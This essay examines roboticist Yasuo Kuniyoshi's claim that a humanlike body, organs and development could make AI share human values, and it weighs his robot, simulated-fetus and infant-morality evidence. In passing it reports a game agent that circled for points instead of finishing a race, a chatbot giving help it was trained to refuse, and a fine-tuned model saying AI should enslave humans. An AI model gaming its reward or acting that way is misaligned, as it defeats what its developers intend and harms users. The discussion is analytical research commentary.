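# Yasuo Kuniyoshi's public views on AI, human values and society

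## The University of Tokyo interview and the robot experiments behind it

Yasuo Kuniyoshi (國吉康夫) is a Japanese roboticist who directs the Next Generation Artificial Intelligence Research Center at the University of Tokyo. For more than thirty years he has studied human intelligence by building robots and simulated bodies. He argues that an AI system will share human values reliably only if it has something like a human body and early development. He has made parts of this case in four public statements. The oldest and simplest is a University of Tokyo interview. The others are slides for Japan's education and science ministry in 2024, a keynote to neuroscientists in 2025 and a lecture on robots in society in November 2026.

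According to the short biography published with the abstract of his keynote, *From Embodiment To Super-Embodiment* (2025), Kuniyoshi took his doctorate at the University of Tokyo in 1991 and joined the Electrotechnical Laboratory, a government research institute. He was a visiting scholar at MIT's AI Lab in 1996–97, returned to the University of Tokyo as an associate professor in 2001 and became a full professor in 2005. He has run the AI centre since 2016. He is also programme director of Moonshot Goal 3, a Japanese government programme for robots that live alongside people, according to Moriyama's *AIに「人間性」や「道徳」は宿るか、東大・國吉氏が語るフィジカルAIの未来* (2026).

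### The interview and the fainting passenger

The University of Tokyo's *In pursuit of artificial intelligence with a human mind* is a short web feature that Takehiro Mizutani wrote from an interview with Kuniyoshi. Its first figure has a 2017 University of Tokyo copyright mark, and on 15 April of that year The Japan Times (2017) printed, almost word for word, the sentence in which Kuniyoshi describes his ultimate aim. Unless both texts drew on an earlier one, the feature appeared between January and mid-April 2017.

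Mizutani was therefore thinking of AI such as speech recognisers, chess programs and automated driving. Each did its own job as well as a person or better, but none could do anything its makers had not intended. The criticism that each system can do only one job is now dated, since a single general-purpose model converses, plays chess and writes software. The other criticism concerns situations that nobody planned for, which the feature illustrates with a car.

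A passenger tells a self-driving car to take her to the University of Tokyo. On the way, she starts to feel sick and faint. A human driver would drive to a hospital, but the car continues to the university unless somebody programmed it beforehand to do otherwise.

If the car cannot detect fainting, an engineer could add a camera to the cabin, and if it detects fainting but has no rule connecting that to the route, an engineer could write one. Kuniyoshi's complaint would still apply, because no list can cover everything that might happen to a passenger, and the car has nothing to fall back on when its list runs out. A human driver does, because he knows what it is like to feel faint and understands that a request to go to the university no longer holds when the person who made it is about to pass out. Mizutani does not spell out this point about the driver, but it is the natural reading of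 the aim Kuniyoshi states at the end, a robot that understands people "based on its own experiences and bodily sensations".

Researchers today would class the car example as a problem of alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and conduct fit what people intend and value. The word does not appear in the interview, but Kuniyoshi used it two years later, in an abstract of March 2019. He attributed the unreliability of current AI to the practice of optimising input-output systems on large but limited data sets, which in his view leaves out "alignment to human nature" (Kuniyoshi, 2019). This differs from alignment to a person's instructions, and the difference matters because having a body could plausibly align an AI with human nature but would not obviously make it follow instructions.

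The car example shows that the AI lacks something, but it doesn't show that only a body could supply it. A system that had learned from enough written accounts of people falling ill might well turn towards the hospital, and nothing Kuniyoshi says in the interview rules that out. His reasons for thinking a body would help come from his robot experiments.

### What a body contributes to behaviour

Kuniyoshi uses "embodiment" to mean the way a body's shape, materials, senses and physics constrain and structure everything an agent does and perceives. In his 2024 ministry slides, *真に人間のためになる次世代AIへ* ("Towards next-generation AI that truly benefits people"), he says embodiment is more than a physical interface through which an AI exchanges inputs and outputs with the world.

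The fullest account is Kuniyoshi's (2019) review article in *Philosophical Transactions B*, *Fusing autonomy and sociality via embodied emergence and development*, which gives the example of a swinging arm. The arm can follow infinitely many paths, but the distance from shoulder to elbow is the same on all of them. Kuniyoshi calls such a constraint "orthogonal" to behaviour because it doesn't select any particular movement, yet every movement obeys it, including those nobody foresaw. The car lacks this property, since a network trained on examples carries no guarantee for inputs unlike those examples.

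Kuniyoshi also argues that a robot whose body partly resembles ours shares some of our constraints, so its behaviour "cannot be totally bizarre". He compares this to the way we can usually make sense of what a dog is doing. The comparison supports his argument less than it seems to, because dogs also get hungry and frightened, and they have lived with people for millennia. Having legs and a spine may be a small part of why we can understand them.

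A body's mechanics can do work that engineers usually assign to a controller. The slides include Tad McGeer's passive dynamic walker of 1990, a pair of mechanical legs that walks by its mechanics alone, with no motor or computer. The University of Tokyo feature describes two machines that Kuniyoshi's own group built on the same principle in the 2000s. One had an animal-like arrangement of muscles and bones and could leap from the floor onto a chair by tensing its whole body and then relaxing in flight. The other was a humanoid that got up from lying on its back by swinging its legs to build momentum.

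When the group analysed how people stand up this way, it found that attempts varied greatly except around the moment when the soles of the feet touch the ground. Every successful attempt passed through the same narrow range of movement there. A robot that gets this moment right can be imprecise before and after it. In the slides Kuniyoshi calls such a point a *tsubo*, a place where a small deviation decides success or failure, and says that elsewhere one can leave the movement to the body.

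From these robots, Kuniyoshi and his colleagues concluded that human behaviour arises more from the body's constraints and its interaction with the environment than from regulation by the central nervous system. The experiments show that a body can take over a large share of the control in jumping and standing up. They do not establish the broader conclusion, because they do not show how large that share is in people or in less athletic activities.

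### Chaotic limbs

Both robots performed actions that their designers had chosen, but Kuniyoshi next makes the stronger claim that a body can find actions nobody chose. This is called emergence, where simpler parts interact to produce ordered behaviour that nobody programmed. The central experiments, in Kuniyoshi and Suzuki's *Dynamic emergence and adaptation of behavior through embodiment as coupled chaotic field* (2004), used bodies modelled in a dynamics simulator.

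Their building block is the logistic map, a rule that turns one number into the next:

f(x) = 1 − αx²

For values of α between about 1.4 and 2, repeated application yields a series that stays within bounds and never settles into a repeating cycle. That is chaos in the technical sense. Two units that start almost equal soon drift apart. The physicist Kunihiko Kaneko had studied what happens when many such units influence one another, and Pitti, Lungarella and Kuniyoshi (2005), in *Quantification of Emergent Behaviors Induced by Feedback Resonance of Chaos*, give the standard equation for N units:

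xᵢ(t+1) = (1 − ε) f(xᵢ(t)) + (ε/N) Σⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

Each unit's next value is mostly its own output, with a fraction ε of the average output of all units mixed in. For example, suppose two units with α = 1.8 and ε = 0.2 start at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.6. These numbers were chosen for convenience and don't come from an experiment.

- Step 1: f(0.5) = 0.55 and f(0.6) = 0.352, with an average of 0.451. So x₁ = 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.451 = 0.5302, and x₂ = 0.8 × 0.352 + 0.2 × 0.451 = 0.3718.
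- Step 2: f(0.5302) ≈ 0.4940 and f(0.3718) ≈ 0.7512, with an average of about 0.6226. So x₁ ≈ 0.5197 and x₂ ≈ 0.7255.

The gap between the units grows from 0.10 to 0.16 to 0.21. Without the coupling (ε = 0), it would have grown from 0.10 to 0.20 to 0.32. The chaotic rule drives the units apart while the coupling pulls them together. With many units, these opposing effects produce a great variety of partly ordered patterns.

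Kuniyoshi and Suzuki's idea was to couple the units through a body. In the base model, each unit drives one muscle or leg and receives a reading only from a sensor in that same limb, with no direct signals between units. But when one leg pushes, the trunk shifts, which changes the angle of every other leg and therefore the reading each of the other units receives. This mechanical coupling replaces the averaging term in the equation and varies from moment to moment with the body's posture and the ground under it.

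One simulated body was an "insect" with twelve legs in a ring, each hung on springs. Within a few seconds, its initial random twitching turned into regular locomotion, though Kuniyoshi and Suzuki supplied no training or reward. In a later test, which Kuniyoshi describes in the review, the insect walked into a wall. The stable timing between its legs became chaotic on contact, and after about two and a half seconds a new pattern formed and moved it in another direction. No part of the system represents a wall or an intention to avoid one. The old gait was no longer physically possible, and the units' activity kept changing until a workable gait emerged.

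This impressive result bears directly on the car, because the machine copes with an event it has no instructions for. But the order depends on someone finding the right setting for α. Pitti and colleagues drove a simulated ring of ten spring-linked segments with the same kind of unit and raised α step by step. At zero the ring lay still. Just below 0.1 it balanced, at 0.1 it began to roll, and between 0.15 and 0.4 it rocked, rolled, sped up and very occasionally jumped. Above 1.2 all coherent movement vanished, because the units' activity had become too strong for the sensors to influence. The whole productive range lies below about 1.4, the threshold at which a single isolated unit turns chaotic. In this robot at least, the useful movement came from units that would not be chaotic on their own.

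The other qualification is that the insect did whatever its body made easy, which need not be what anyone wants. Kuniyoshi and Suzuki proposed a way to introduce goals without destroying the emergent behaviour. Eight years later Shim and Husbands (2012), who built on the model, judged that nobody had yet clearly shown a general way to use chaos to achieve goals, and offered their own method. Kuniyoshi says in the review that they greatly improved the framework.

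### The simulated fetus

An insect that can only avoid walls is far from having a mind. Kuniyoshi plans to close that gap through what he calls the constructive approach, which studies a human capacity by building a model or robot in which it might arise. Researchers guess a minimal set of starting principles, put them into a body, let it run, compare the outcome with real human development and revise the guess. He starts before birth because small errors compound during development, and the womb is a simpler and quieter environment to model than a nursery.

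In the review he summarises the version that he published with Yamada and colleagues in *Scientific Reports* in 2016. It models a fetus at 32 weeks of gestation, with 390 muscles and 3,000 touch sensors in the skin, floating in simulated amniotic fluid inside an elastic sphere. Each muscle has its own oscillator, a biologically realistic replacement for the chaotic map, in a model spinal cord. Again, the oscillators interact only through the body. Sensory signals go to a model cortex of 2.6 million neurons and 5.3 billion synapses. A synapse grows stronger when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, so the cortex gradually learns whatever regularities the body's movements produce.

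The team let the fetus move and learn for 1,000 simulated seconds. They then repeated the simulation with an identical fetus lying on a flat, hard surface in air, which Kuniyoshi describes as an extreme version of preterm birth. Afterwards they stimulated each body part and recorded which areas of the cortex responded. The cortex that had learned in the womb responded strongly, with a distinct area for each body part, while the other cortex's responses were weaker and overlapped. For signals from muscles and joints, 21.1 per cent of the responding regions reacted only to several body parts together after learning in the womb, compared with 32.0 per cent after learning outside it.

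In fluid, pressure acts on the whole of a moving arm at once, so touch signals within the arm rise and fall together, while the legs drift independently. On a hard surface, a kick changes the pressure on the back, so signals from separate body parts become linked. Because the bodies, brains and learning rules were the same in both conditions, the difference in the maps must come from the surroundings. The fluid, wall and floor all changed together, so it is harder to say which matters most.

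In a follow-up, the team transplanted both trained cortices into 40-week bodies, laid them on a flat surface and moved an arm in front of their eyes. The cortex trained in the womb responded more strongly to the combination of sight and touch. An earlier, cruder model tested the role of the skin. With touch sensors packed densely on the face, hands and feet, as in humans, the fetus developed more jerky limb movements, and then more hand-to-face contacts, than it did with evenly spread sensors. Real fetuses show both changes in the same order. This may be the best evidence for Kuniyoshi's thesis of the results in the review, because changing only the layout of the touch sensors changed the movements the fetus developed.

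Evidence from real infants also supports this idea. In a study covered in Lab Manager's *Babies Kicking in the Womb Are Creating a Map of Their Bodies*, University College London researchers measured the brainwaves of newborns who kicked during REM sleep. When a baby moved its right hand, fast brainwaves followed immediately in the part of the left hemisphere that processes touch for that hand. This is consistent with the brain mapping the body through movement, but it doesn't prove that the movements build the map.

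### The distance from body maps to values

Kuniyoshi opens the review by asking for AI that acts "in alignment with human values". The experiments concern gaits, limb movements and maps of the body, and none of them measures human values. He connects them to values through a developmental scenario that he labels a hypothesis.

In rough outline, the account begins in the fluid of the womb, where the fetus learns which sensations go with which of its movements. As the womb gets tighter, the fetus touches itself and learns that a touch felt in two places at once means its own body, while the wall and the umbilical cord are something else. After birth, other people's touches match none of its own movements, so its predictions fail. To correct them, the brain starts to supply the missing motor signals, as if it had made the other person's movement. That circuit gives rise to imitation, a firmer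 sense of self and finally a model of what the other person sees, feels and wants. Kuniyoshi claims to have filled in the first step, the body map formed in the fluid.

Even the complete scenario would yield only an agent that understands other people, and a swindler can do that without caring about their welfare. Kuniyoshi proposes emotion as the source of that care. He thinks emotion is the basis of any value system and rests on interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state, such as heartbeat and breathing. The 2016 fetus model has no internal organs and no brain structures below the cortex. He wants to add both, which he calls "extremely challenging and cumbersome". By 2025 he was using the term super-embodiment for embodiment extended to organs and beyond.

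In the review's one paragraph on morality, Kuniyoshi cites a study in which infants of six and ten months, too young to speak, showed a sense of right and wrong. He infers a "possibility" that morality grows partly out of early movement and emotion. He suggests that if someone could model that growth, engineers could build morality into the base of a system instead of adding it later as rules or training data. The insect turned away from the wall because the wall pushed back on its legs, but the experiments up to 2019 don't address what would push back in the same way on an agent about to harm someone.

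## The 2024 ministry presentation on AI failures and the bodily roots of morality

In slides for Japan's education and science ministry in 2024, Kuniyoshi suggested that disgust might restrain such an agent. People seem to perceive an immoral act partly as ugly and nauseating, and he suspects this feeling involves the inner organs as well as the brain. He raises the idea near the end of a longer argument about why current AI fails and how a moral sense might develop.

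The slides went to a ministry subcommittee on basic research that met on 11 June 2024. In an overview in the same meeting papers, Toshikazu Fukushima of the Japan Science and Technology Agency noted that Japanese groups were busy catching up with existing AI models and applying them. He focused instead on basic research that could lead to the next generation of models, the kind of research Kuniyoshi was proposing.

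### What Kuniyoshi thinks is wrong with current AI

Kuniyoshi starts from his earlier complaint that a network trained on limited data can fail on unfamiliar inputs, and adds that nobody can predict when it will. In one of his examples, from 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues made an image classifier miscategorize photographs by changing them too slightly for a person to notice. Kuniyoshi treats the strangeness of such errors as a danger in itself, because people can't anticipate mistakes that no person would make and will be slow to accept machines that make them.

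He also points to a case that OpenAI described in 2016. A program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon, hitting targets for points, and never finished the race. The designers had rewarded it for its score, although they wanted it to win the race.

Kuniyoshi attributes these failures to a lack of meaning. He quotes Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or let one come to harm, and asks what "harm" is. A dentist hurts people and a surgeon cuts them open, so a robot can't apply the law by looking for pain or wounds. It would need to connect the word to things in the world, which philosophers call the symbol grounding problem. It would also need to judge which of an action's countless consequences matter, a version of the frame problem.

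The examples show that the systems are brittle, but they are weaker evidence that the systems don't understand what "harm" means. A person who knows what harm is can still be tricked into causing it. Kuniyoshi offers no test to distinguish a system that understands "harm" but sometimes fails from one that never understood it.

### Is RLHF shallow?

The usual remedy for bad responses in 2024 was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a model that already writes fluent text, have it produce several responses to the same request and ask people which is better. From many such choices they train a second network, the reward model, to give each response a score r. A common rule for turning scores into predicted choices is

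P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

so a response that scores one point higher should win about 73 per cent of the time. The developers then adjust the original model so that its responses earn higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

Kuniyoshi calls this "shallow" (浅い) because it deals with bad responses by controlling the output, and he expects it to fail outside the training data. He gives the example of a chatbot providing dangerous help that it had been trained to refuse.

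Strictly speaking, RLHF changes the same internal weights that the model uses for everything else, rather than filtering the output, so it could in principle change a great deal. But the people comparing responses see only the output, and quite a small change to the model may be enough for a good score.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after safety training and found most of the difference in the first few words of a response. This is close to what Kuniyoshi meant. The paper also found a partial remedy that required no body. A model trained on responses that begin badly and then turn into a refusal held up better against several kinds of attack.

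In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples of computer code with undisclosed security flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave disturbing answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. This partly supports Kuniyoshi, because a modest amount of extra training undid good behaviour. But it also counts against him, because training on outputs evidently affected something general in the model. The charge of shallowness therefore looks fair as a description of some safety training, but not as a limit on what training can do.

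### What a body would guarantee

Kuniyoshi wants AI to keep to certain standards even in situations it never trained for, and he thinks embodiment could become the principle that ensures this. In the slides, he repeats his argument that an arm's length constrains every movement it could make, and now extends it to the organs and metabolism. He is looking for one theory of brain, body and surroundings.

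His model for such a theory is a soft robot arm, patterned on an octopus's, from Kohei Nakajima's research. A motor moves one end of a silicone arm in a tank of water while sensors record how the arm bends. Each bend depends partly on the movements just before it, so the arm carries a short memory of its input. A computer then forms a weighted sum of the sensor readings sᵢ:

y(t) = Σᵢ wᵢ sᵢ(t)

Training adjusts only the weights wᵢ, and the silicone and water do the rest of the computation. Engineers call this physical reservoir computing. Kuniyoshi takes this to mean that a body in its environment can work much like a recurrent neural network, one whose activity feeds back into itself, and so can share a mathematical description with the brain.

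The octopus arm is good evidence that a body can compute, but it doesn't help with the guarantee. Physical constraints exclude only what is physically impossible. An arm that can hand someone a glass of water can also throw the water in their face under the same physical constraints. If a body supplies moral standards, they must come from something other than its mechanics, and Kuniyoshi looks for them in the organs.

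### Organs, interoception and emotion

The final slide outlines how a moral sense might develop, and Kuniyoshi labels it a hypothesis. Read with the earlier slides, the outline has two strands. One runs from the inner organs through interoception and emotion to a sense of beauty. The other runs from movement through the distinction between self and other to an understanding of what other people are doing. The strands meet in the judgement that an act is good or bad. Kuniyoshi writes that how morality connects to the body, and by what route, is unsolved.

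For the lowest links, he cites a computer model he built with researchers at Toyota's central laboratory. *Respiratory entrainment of the locus coeruleus modulates arousal level* (Iwamoto, Yonekura et al., 2023) starts from the observation that a rocking chair sends people to sleep while an earthquake wakes them. The model simulates lungs, a heart and the brainstem centres that control both. Its central component is the locus coeruleus, a small brainstem nucleus that supplies the cortex with norepinephrine, a chemical that regulates alertness.

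At rest, the model had a breathing rate of 16 breaths a minute and a heart rate of 68 beats a minute, much like a healthy adult man. The team then fed vibrations of 0.1 to 20 cycles a second into the locus coeruleus. Under strong vibration at 1.1 cycles a second, breathing synchronized with the vibration at one breath per cycle and reached 66 breaths a minute, while arousal stayed high. At 10 cycles a second, the coupling was looser, breathing fell to 32 breaths a minute and arousal dropped, but the heart rate hardly changed, going from 92 to 90 beats a minute. Iwamoto and colleagues suggest that the high-arousal state prepares the body to fight or flee, that the low-arousal state prepares it to freeze, and that the coupling protects the heart in both.

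In this simulation, breathing shapes the signal that the brainstem sends to the cortex. Kuniyoshi's slide describes the work as a model of organs, brainstem and cortex, but the model includes the cortex only as the signal's destination. The team also had to assume how strongly real vibration would drive the locus coeruleus.

A bigger gap for Kuniyoshi's purposes is that the model produces only arousal. Psychologists often describe emotion along two dimensions, arousal and valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is. Someone can be equally aroused at a football match and during a mugging, so a judgement of good and bad would need something like valence. Kuniyoshi also refers to *Descartes' Error* (1994), in which the neurologist Antonio Damasio argued that bodily feelings guide decisions. On the slide he asks whether the system running from organs to cognition is the basis of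 moral judgement.

### Beauty and goodness in the same patch of cortex

Kuniyoshi connects emotion to morality through beauty. He cites Plato's ideal of a person who is both good and beautiful. He also cites research on the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region near the midline just above the eyes. According to the slides, both beauty and morality activate this region.

Ishizu and Zeki (2011), in *Toward A Brain-Based Theory of Beauty*, scanned 21 people while they looked at paintings and listened to music. They saw each painting or heard each excerpt for 16 seconds, then rated it beautiful, indifferent or ugly. The medial orbitofrontal cortex was the only cortical area that responded more to beautiful than to ugly works in both painting and music, and its activity rose with the rating.

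This experiment contained no moral task. Its results on ugliness also fit poorly with a chain from immorality to ugliness to nausea. Ugly paintings produced more activity than beautiful ones in several areas, including the amygdala, which is involved in fear. Ugly music produced no such difference, and Ishizu and Zeki found no area that responded to ugliness in both arts.

In a more relevant study on the same slide, Tsukiura and Cabeza (2011) had people rate the attractiveness of faces and the goodness of hypothetical actions. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex rose with both ratings, while activity in the insula, which takes part in interoception, fell with both. The study compares beauty and goodness directly, and the insula finding is the sort of result Kuniyoshi's hypothesis would predict.

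It still doesn't show that morality derives from beauty or from bodily feeling. Ishizu and Zeki call the medial orbitofrontal cortex an acknowledged pleasure and reward centre, and note that different tasks activate different, sometimes overlapping parts of it. If the region registers how much a person values something, it should respond to both a kind act and a beautiful face, even if the two judgements have separate origins. A scan also averages over many neurons, so two groups of cells with different functions can look like one active spot.

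Kuniyoshi also cites stronger kinds of evidence. Koenigs and colleagues (2007) found that patients with damage to a neighbouring and partly overlapping region were more willing than other people to approve of harming one person to save several. Unlike scans of healthy people, studies of brain damage can show that a region contributes to normal moral judgement, but they leave open whether that contribution has anything to do with beauty. Matsumura and Ishizu (2023), in Kuniyoshi's summary, found that exposing people to beauty changed their empathy and moral choices. This is evidence that beauty influences morality, but an effect on adults in a laboratory falls well short of explaining how infants acquire a moral sense.

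### Understanding what others do

Judging an act requires some idea of what the other person is doing, and Kuniyoshi can draw on his own work with robots here. His early work on a robot that learned by watching people won an award at a leading AI conference in 1993. The slides also show recent robots that imitate people well enough to thread a needle and peel a banana.

These manipulation tasks are difficult, but they don't fit the argument well. The slide on the banana robot mentions training on 180,000 episodes of behaviour, so the robot depends on learning from examples, the method whose failures Kuniyoshi describes at the start. It also has no organs. Kuniyoshi openly acknowledges that imitation leaves something out. After listing the research on understanding actions and inferring goals, he asks, "But what about judging good and bad?"

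### Infants who side with the victim

Kuniyoshi relies on the developmental psychologist Yasuhiro Kanakogi to explain how that judgement begins. Kanakogi, Inoue and colleagues tested 132 infants aged six to ten months in *Preverbal infants affirm third-party interventions that protect victims from aggressors* (2017). Kanakogi's 2018 slides, *赤ちゃんは生まれながらに正しく，やさしいのか？* ("Are babies born just and kind?"), give the numbers for each experiment.

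Twenty infants aged six months watched animations in which a blue ball with eyes attacked a yellow one while a square looked on. In one version the square moved between the balls, and in the other a square of a different colour did not. The experimenters then offered the infants real models of both squares, and 17 of the 20 reached for the one that had intervened. If infants were choosing at random, the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.26 per cent.

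When the balls had no eyes and no longer moved by themselves, another 20 infants split 10 to 10. When the balls interacted without aggression, the split was 8 to 12. So the infants weren't simply drawn to squares that move between balls. Kanakogi concluded from the looking times of 32 more infants that six-month-olds regard the intervention as bad for the attacker and good for the victim. In the last experiment, ten-month-olds preferred a square that intervened on purpose to one that did so by accident, but six-month-olds did not.

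In the other study, *Third-party punishment by preverbal infants*, Kanakogi, Miyazaki and colleagues (2022) used an eye tracker to follow the gaze of eight-month-olds. When an infant looked at one of two shapes for half a second, a stone fell and crushed that shape. The infants did this ten times, watched one shape attack the other, and then had ten more turns.

The first 24 infants looked at the attacker more after the film, but the evidence was weak. The data were only about 2.5 times as probable under a model with a change as under one without, a ratio called the Bayes factor. Kanakogi and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with 24 new infants and obtained a Bayes factor of 24.4, which counts as strong evidence.

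They also ran three controls with 24 infants each. In one, the stone landed softly; in another, it hit the chosen shape only half the time; and in the third, the shapes looked lifeless. None produced a clear increase. The lifeless control is the least convincing, because its result did not differ reliably from those of the main experiments. The researchers acknowledge that infants might expect both shapes to get the same treatment, and that they can't tell whether the infants knew they were punishing anyone.

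Kuniyoshi stresses that these infants can't yet speak, and says theirs is "a different world from LLMs" (large language models). If the findings hold, they suggest that something like moral preference can exist without language, but not that it requires a body, since every infant in the experiments also had an evolved brain and months of care from other people. In the University of Tokyo's press release on the 2017 study, *心に刻み込まれた正義* ("Justice engraved in the heart"), the team said the preference was more likely inborn than learned. That reading is awkward for Kuniyoshi, because if the preference comes from evolution, a robot with a human-like body and childhood would not necessarily acquire it.

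Kanakogi mentions an explanation that would fit Kuniyoshi's view better. Seeing a collision might arouse automatic empathy with the victim's pain, and so a wish to protect the weak. But the experiments recorded infants' reaching and looking, which don't measure what they feel.

### Do the infant findings hold up?

Two later studies did not reproduce the best-known finding in this field. In 2007 Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom reported that infants of six and ten months preferred a shape that helped another up a hill to one that pushed it down. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone repeated the study with detailed advice from Hamlin in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (2020), and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper. Lucca and colleagues then organised a much larger replication through ManyBabies, a collaboration of infant laboratories. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025)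 reports on 567 infants in 37 laboratories, and about 49 per cent of those who saw the social version chose the helper. Lucca and colleagues conclude that the preference is weaker than earlier work suggested, develops later or doesn't exist.

The infants in Kanakogi's studies saw an attack, which may be easier to understand than a failed climb, and in the 2022 study they responded by looking instead of reaching. Both differences could affect the results. In the later study *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, infants did look more at helpers, in a scene with a ball. The researchers suggest that looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach, and that the ball scene may produce a larger effect than the hill scene.

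The 2017 experiment is more open to doubt, because it too used animated shapes and a single reach by infants of about the same age. Seventeen out of 20 is a striking result, but with so few infants the true proportion could plausibly be anywhere from about 62 to 97 per cent, and the hill study also looked convincing at first. The large replication doesn't refute Kanakogi's finding, but it is a good reason to repeat his task with as many infants.

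The closest study so far, *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions* (Zeng, Gill and Sommerville, 2026), tested older infants. It showed 160 infants aged 12 to 24 months an adapted version of Kanakogi's scene, then showed them one of the characters sharing out strawberries. Their looking times suggested that they expected protectors and victims to share equally and attackers to share unequally. The result for protectors replicated in 96 new infants, but the result for attackers did not. In an exploratory analysis, infants who had siblings and went to daycare distinguished more sharply between the roles.

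That last result suggests that contact with other people matters. Kuniyoshi's hypothesis allows for this but doesn't give it a special role. To test the bodily part of the hypothesis, researchers would have to compare infants whose movement or interoception had developed differently and see whether their preferences also differed. None of these infant studies made that comparison.

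## The 2025 keynote and the international debate on alignment

On 13 August 2025, Kuniyoshi gave a keynote at the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference in Amsterdam, a meeting for researchers who study minds and brains with computer models. In the talk's abstract, he calls embodiment "crucial" for making AI reliable and aligned, and argues that the concept must be broadened.

Kuniyoshi calls the larger concept super-embodiment. It adds internal organs, metabolism, mental processes and interactions between agents to a body's mechanics and sensory signals. He thinks this extended body can address sensibilities, values and morals, and so bring AI closer to "artificial humanity". He doesn't define that phrase in his abstract, but presumably he means a machine with something like a person's tastes and moral feelings as well as a person's abilities.

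Kuniyoshi had already presented super-embodiment as an approach to "Human Aligned Intelligence/Mind" in a February 2024 journal article. In the keynote's title, he changed "Mind" to "Moral". The experiments he promised the audience came from his existing research, including the simulated fetus and a model of organs connected to the nervous system.

### From similar bodies to shared values

Set out in steps, the argument in the abstract is roughly this:

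1. A body constrains all of an agent's interactions with its surroundings, without dictating what the agent does on any one occasion.
2. Agents with similar bodies face similar constraints.
3. Once "body" includes organs, metabolism and the rest, these constraints shape sensibilities, values and morals.
4. So an AI with a humanlike body will tend to share human values.

Kuniyoshi's robot experiments support step 1 for limbs and joints. The step is almost impossible to deny for super-embodiment, because the definition now includes mental processes and dealings with other agents, which affect everything a person does. But as Kuniyoshi counts more of the mind as body, his claim becomes less useful to an engineer deciding whether a robot needs lungs.

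Step 2 leaves open how similar a robot's body must be to a human's. A humanoid robot with motors and a battery has arms with the same geometry as ours, but it doesn't get hungry. The fetus simulation showed that surroundings matter too, so a humanlike robot might also need a humanlike childhood. Kuniyoshi accepts this, but it makes the project far bigger.

One difficulty for step 3 is that billions of people have much the same organs but disagree about war, abortion and eating animals. Kuniyoshi could fairly answer that nearly everyone still agrees that pain is bad and that children need looking after. However, similar needs can also set people against each other. Two people who understand thirst equally well may fight over the last bottle of water. Kant gave the example of Francis I of France and the emperor Charles V, who were in conflict because both wanted Milan.

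Even if all that is settled, an agent can have human feelings of its own and not care about anyone else's. In a feature on the neurologist Antonio Damasio's research, USC Dornsife, his college at the University of Southern California, describes AI agents as sociopathic by nature because they feel nothing. This comparison is a difficulty for anyone who expects a body to prevent sociopathy, because human sociopaths have stomachs and heartbeats and, according to the feature, fear repercussions for themselves. Kuniyoshi could reply that their emotional processing is unusual and that super-embodiment includes emotional processing. But then anyone's bad behavior could be blamed on the wrong embodiment, and no example could count against step 4.

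Kuniyoshi's position would be more defensible if he claimed only that a shared body is necessary for reliably shared values, not that it is sufficient. In his 2024 slides, he described having the same type of body as people as a foundation for empathy and mutual understanding with them, which can be read as this weaker claim. Sociopaths are not a counterexample to it, because they show only that something else is needed too.

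A system that reliably shared human values without having a body would refute Kuniyoshi's necessity claim. *Against Coercion* (2026) describes two ways this might happen. If moral truths are objective in the way mathematical truths are, an AI has a "decent chance" of discovering them whatever it is made of. Alternatively, an AI might adopt the values that evolved in humans as part of its own worldview. Both are only possibilities, and the paper concedes that even if moral truths exist, how anyone discovers them is an open question. I'd treat the necessity claim as undecided, but the burden of proof is on Kuniyoshi, because he is asking engineers to do something very difficult on the basis of it.

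### Machines with something to lose

The closest Western counterpart to this proposal is Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio's *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). Homeostasis is the process by which a living thing keeps its internal state within the range it can survive. According to Wyrick's summary in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025), Man and Damasio propose that a machine that must keep its own body within such a range gains a kind of vulnerability and might come to express empathy. In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, warned that machines that recognise or perform emotions without feeling any will tend towards sociopathic behaviour, and argued that engineers should therefore make them vulnerable.

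How would vulnerability lead to care? Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, try to answer in the language of reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the consequences of its actions. Their agent is part of the world it acts in, so events can damage its sensors, its motors or its decision-making. It can also reach a terminal state, after which nothing it does makes any difference. To stay clear of such states over a long period, it should keep its options open. They call this empowerment, and in the simple case where every action has one certain outcome it comes to

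E = log₂(number of different states the agent can reach)

An agent whose four possible moves lead to four different places has an empowerment of log₂(4) = 2 bits. A dead agent stays where it is regardless of the move, so its empowerment is log₂(1) = 0 bits.

Other agents matter to an agent because they can increase or reduce its future options. A partner who fetches things and makes repairs is worth keeping healthy, and Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest that an agent may eventually treat a reliable partner as part of itself. The point about usefulness is a familiar argument for cooperation, and it weakens when the partner stops being useful. Eldercare is one of the jobs they have in mind for such machines, yet a frail patient adds very little to a robot's options.

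They also cite simulations in which two agents both had to maintain homeostasis to survive. Agents that could merely observe their partner's condition did not care for it. They did so only when the partner's deviation from a healthy state counted in their own drive. A made-up example shows why. Suppose an agent acts to reduce

D = d₁² + w·d₂²

where d₁ is its own shortage of food, d₂ is its partner's, and w is how much the partner's shortage counts. The agent is one unit short, the partner is three units short, and the agent could give away one unit. With w = 0, giving raises D from 1 to 4, so the agent keeps the food, however clearly it sees that its partner is starving. With w = 1, giving lowers D from 10 to 8, so it shares.

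This is a problem for the argument from similar bodies. The agents had bodily needs in both conditions, but these produced care only when the researchers connected one agent's need to the other's. Christov-Moore and colleagues mention another simulation that looks more favourable, in which an agent gave up some of its freedom of action to let a pet move more. The agent had no explicit goal of helping, but the researchers had included the pet's states in its representation. Its aim was to keep its future as varied as possible, and a pet that moved more served that aim.

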